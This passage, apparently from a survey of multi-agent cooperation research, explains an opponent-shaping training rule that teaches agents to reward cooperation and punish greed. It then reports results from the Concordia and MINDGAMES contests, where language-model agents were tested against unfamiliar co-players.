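$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well lately, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, training favours actions that hurt the other player. The agent therefore learns to reward cooperation and punish greed. Piche and colleagues also had it play some games against stored copies of its earlier selves, so that it would not prepare only for the latest one.

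An ordinary greedy learner then trained against the frozen, already trained agent. It could not exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation. This is a much harder test than playing against a fixed model, but a rival that plans further ahead might do better than a greedy learner. The method also needs access to the other player's rewards, but only during training.

### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

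Contests show how language-model agents perform with partners their designers have never seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated alliances. The final tests used new scenarios and new co-players.

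The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline. Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better during development, which suggests that they had fitted their designs to the practice scenarios. Current models are far stronger than Gemma 2 9B, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

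A larger contest in 2025 drew 944 agents from 76 teams and showed how hard such results are to interpret. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that the rankings were fairly informative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Colonel Blotto, a zero-sum game about dividing troops between battlefields. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, a few models made so many errors that other agents could rank highly just by surviving them. The organisers have since released a fixed set of strong, reliable agents for developers to test new ones against. This makes scores easier to compare, but developers who test against the same set repeatedly may prepare their agents only for those opponents.
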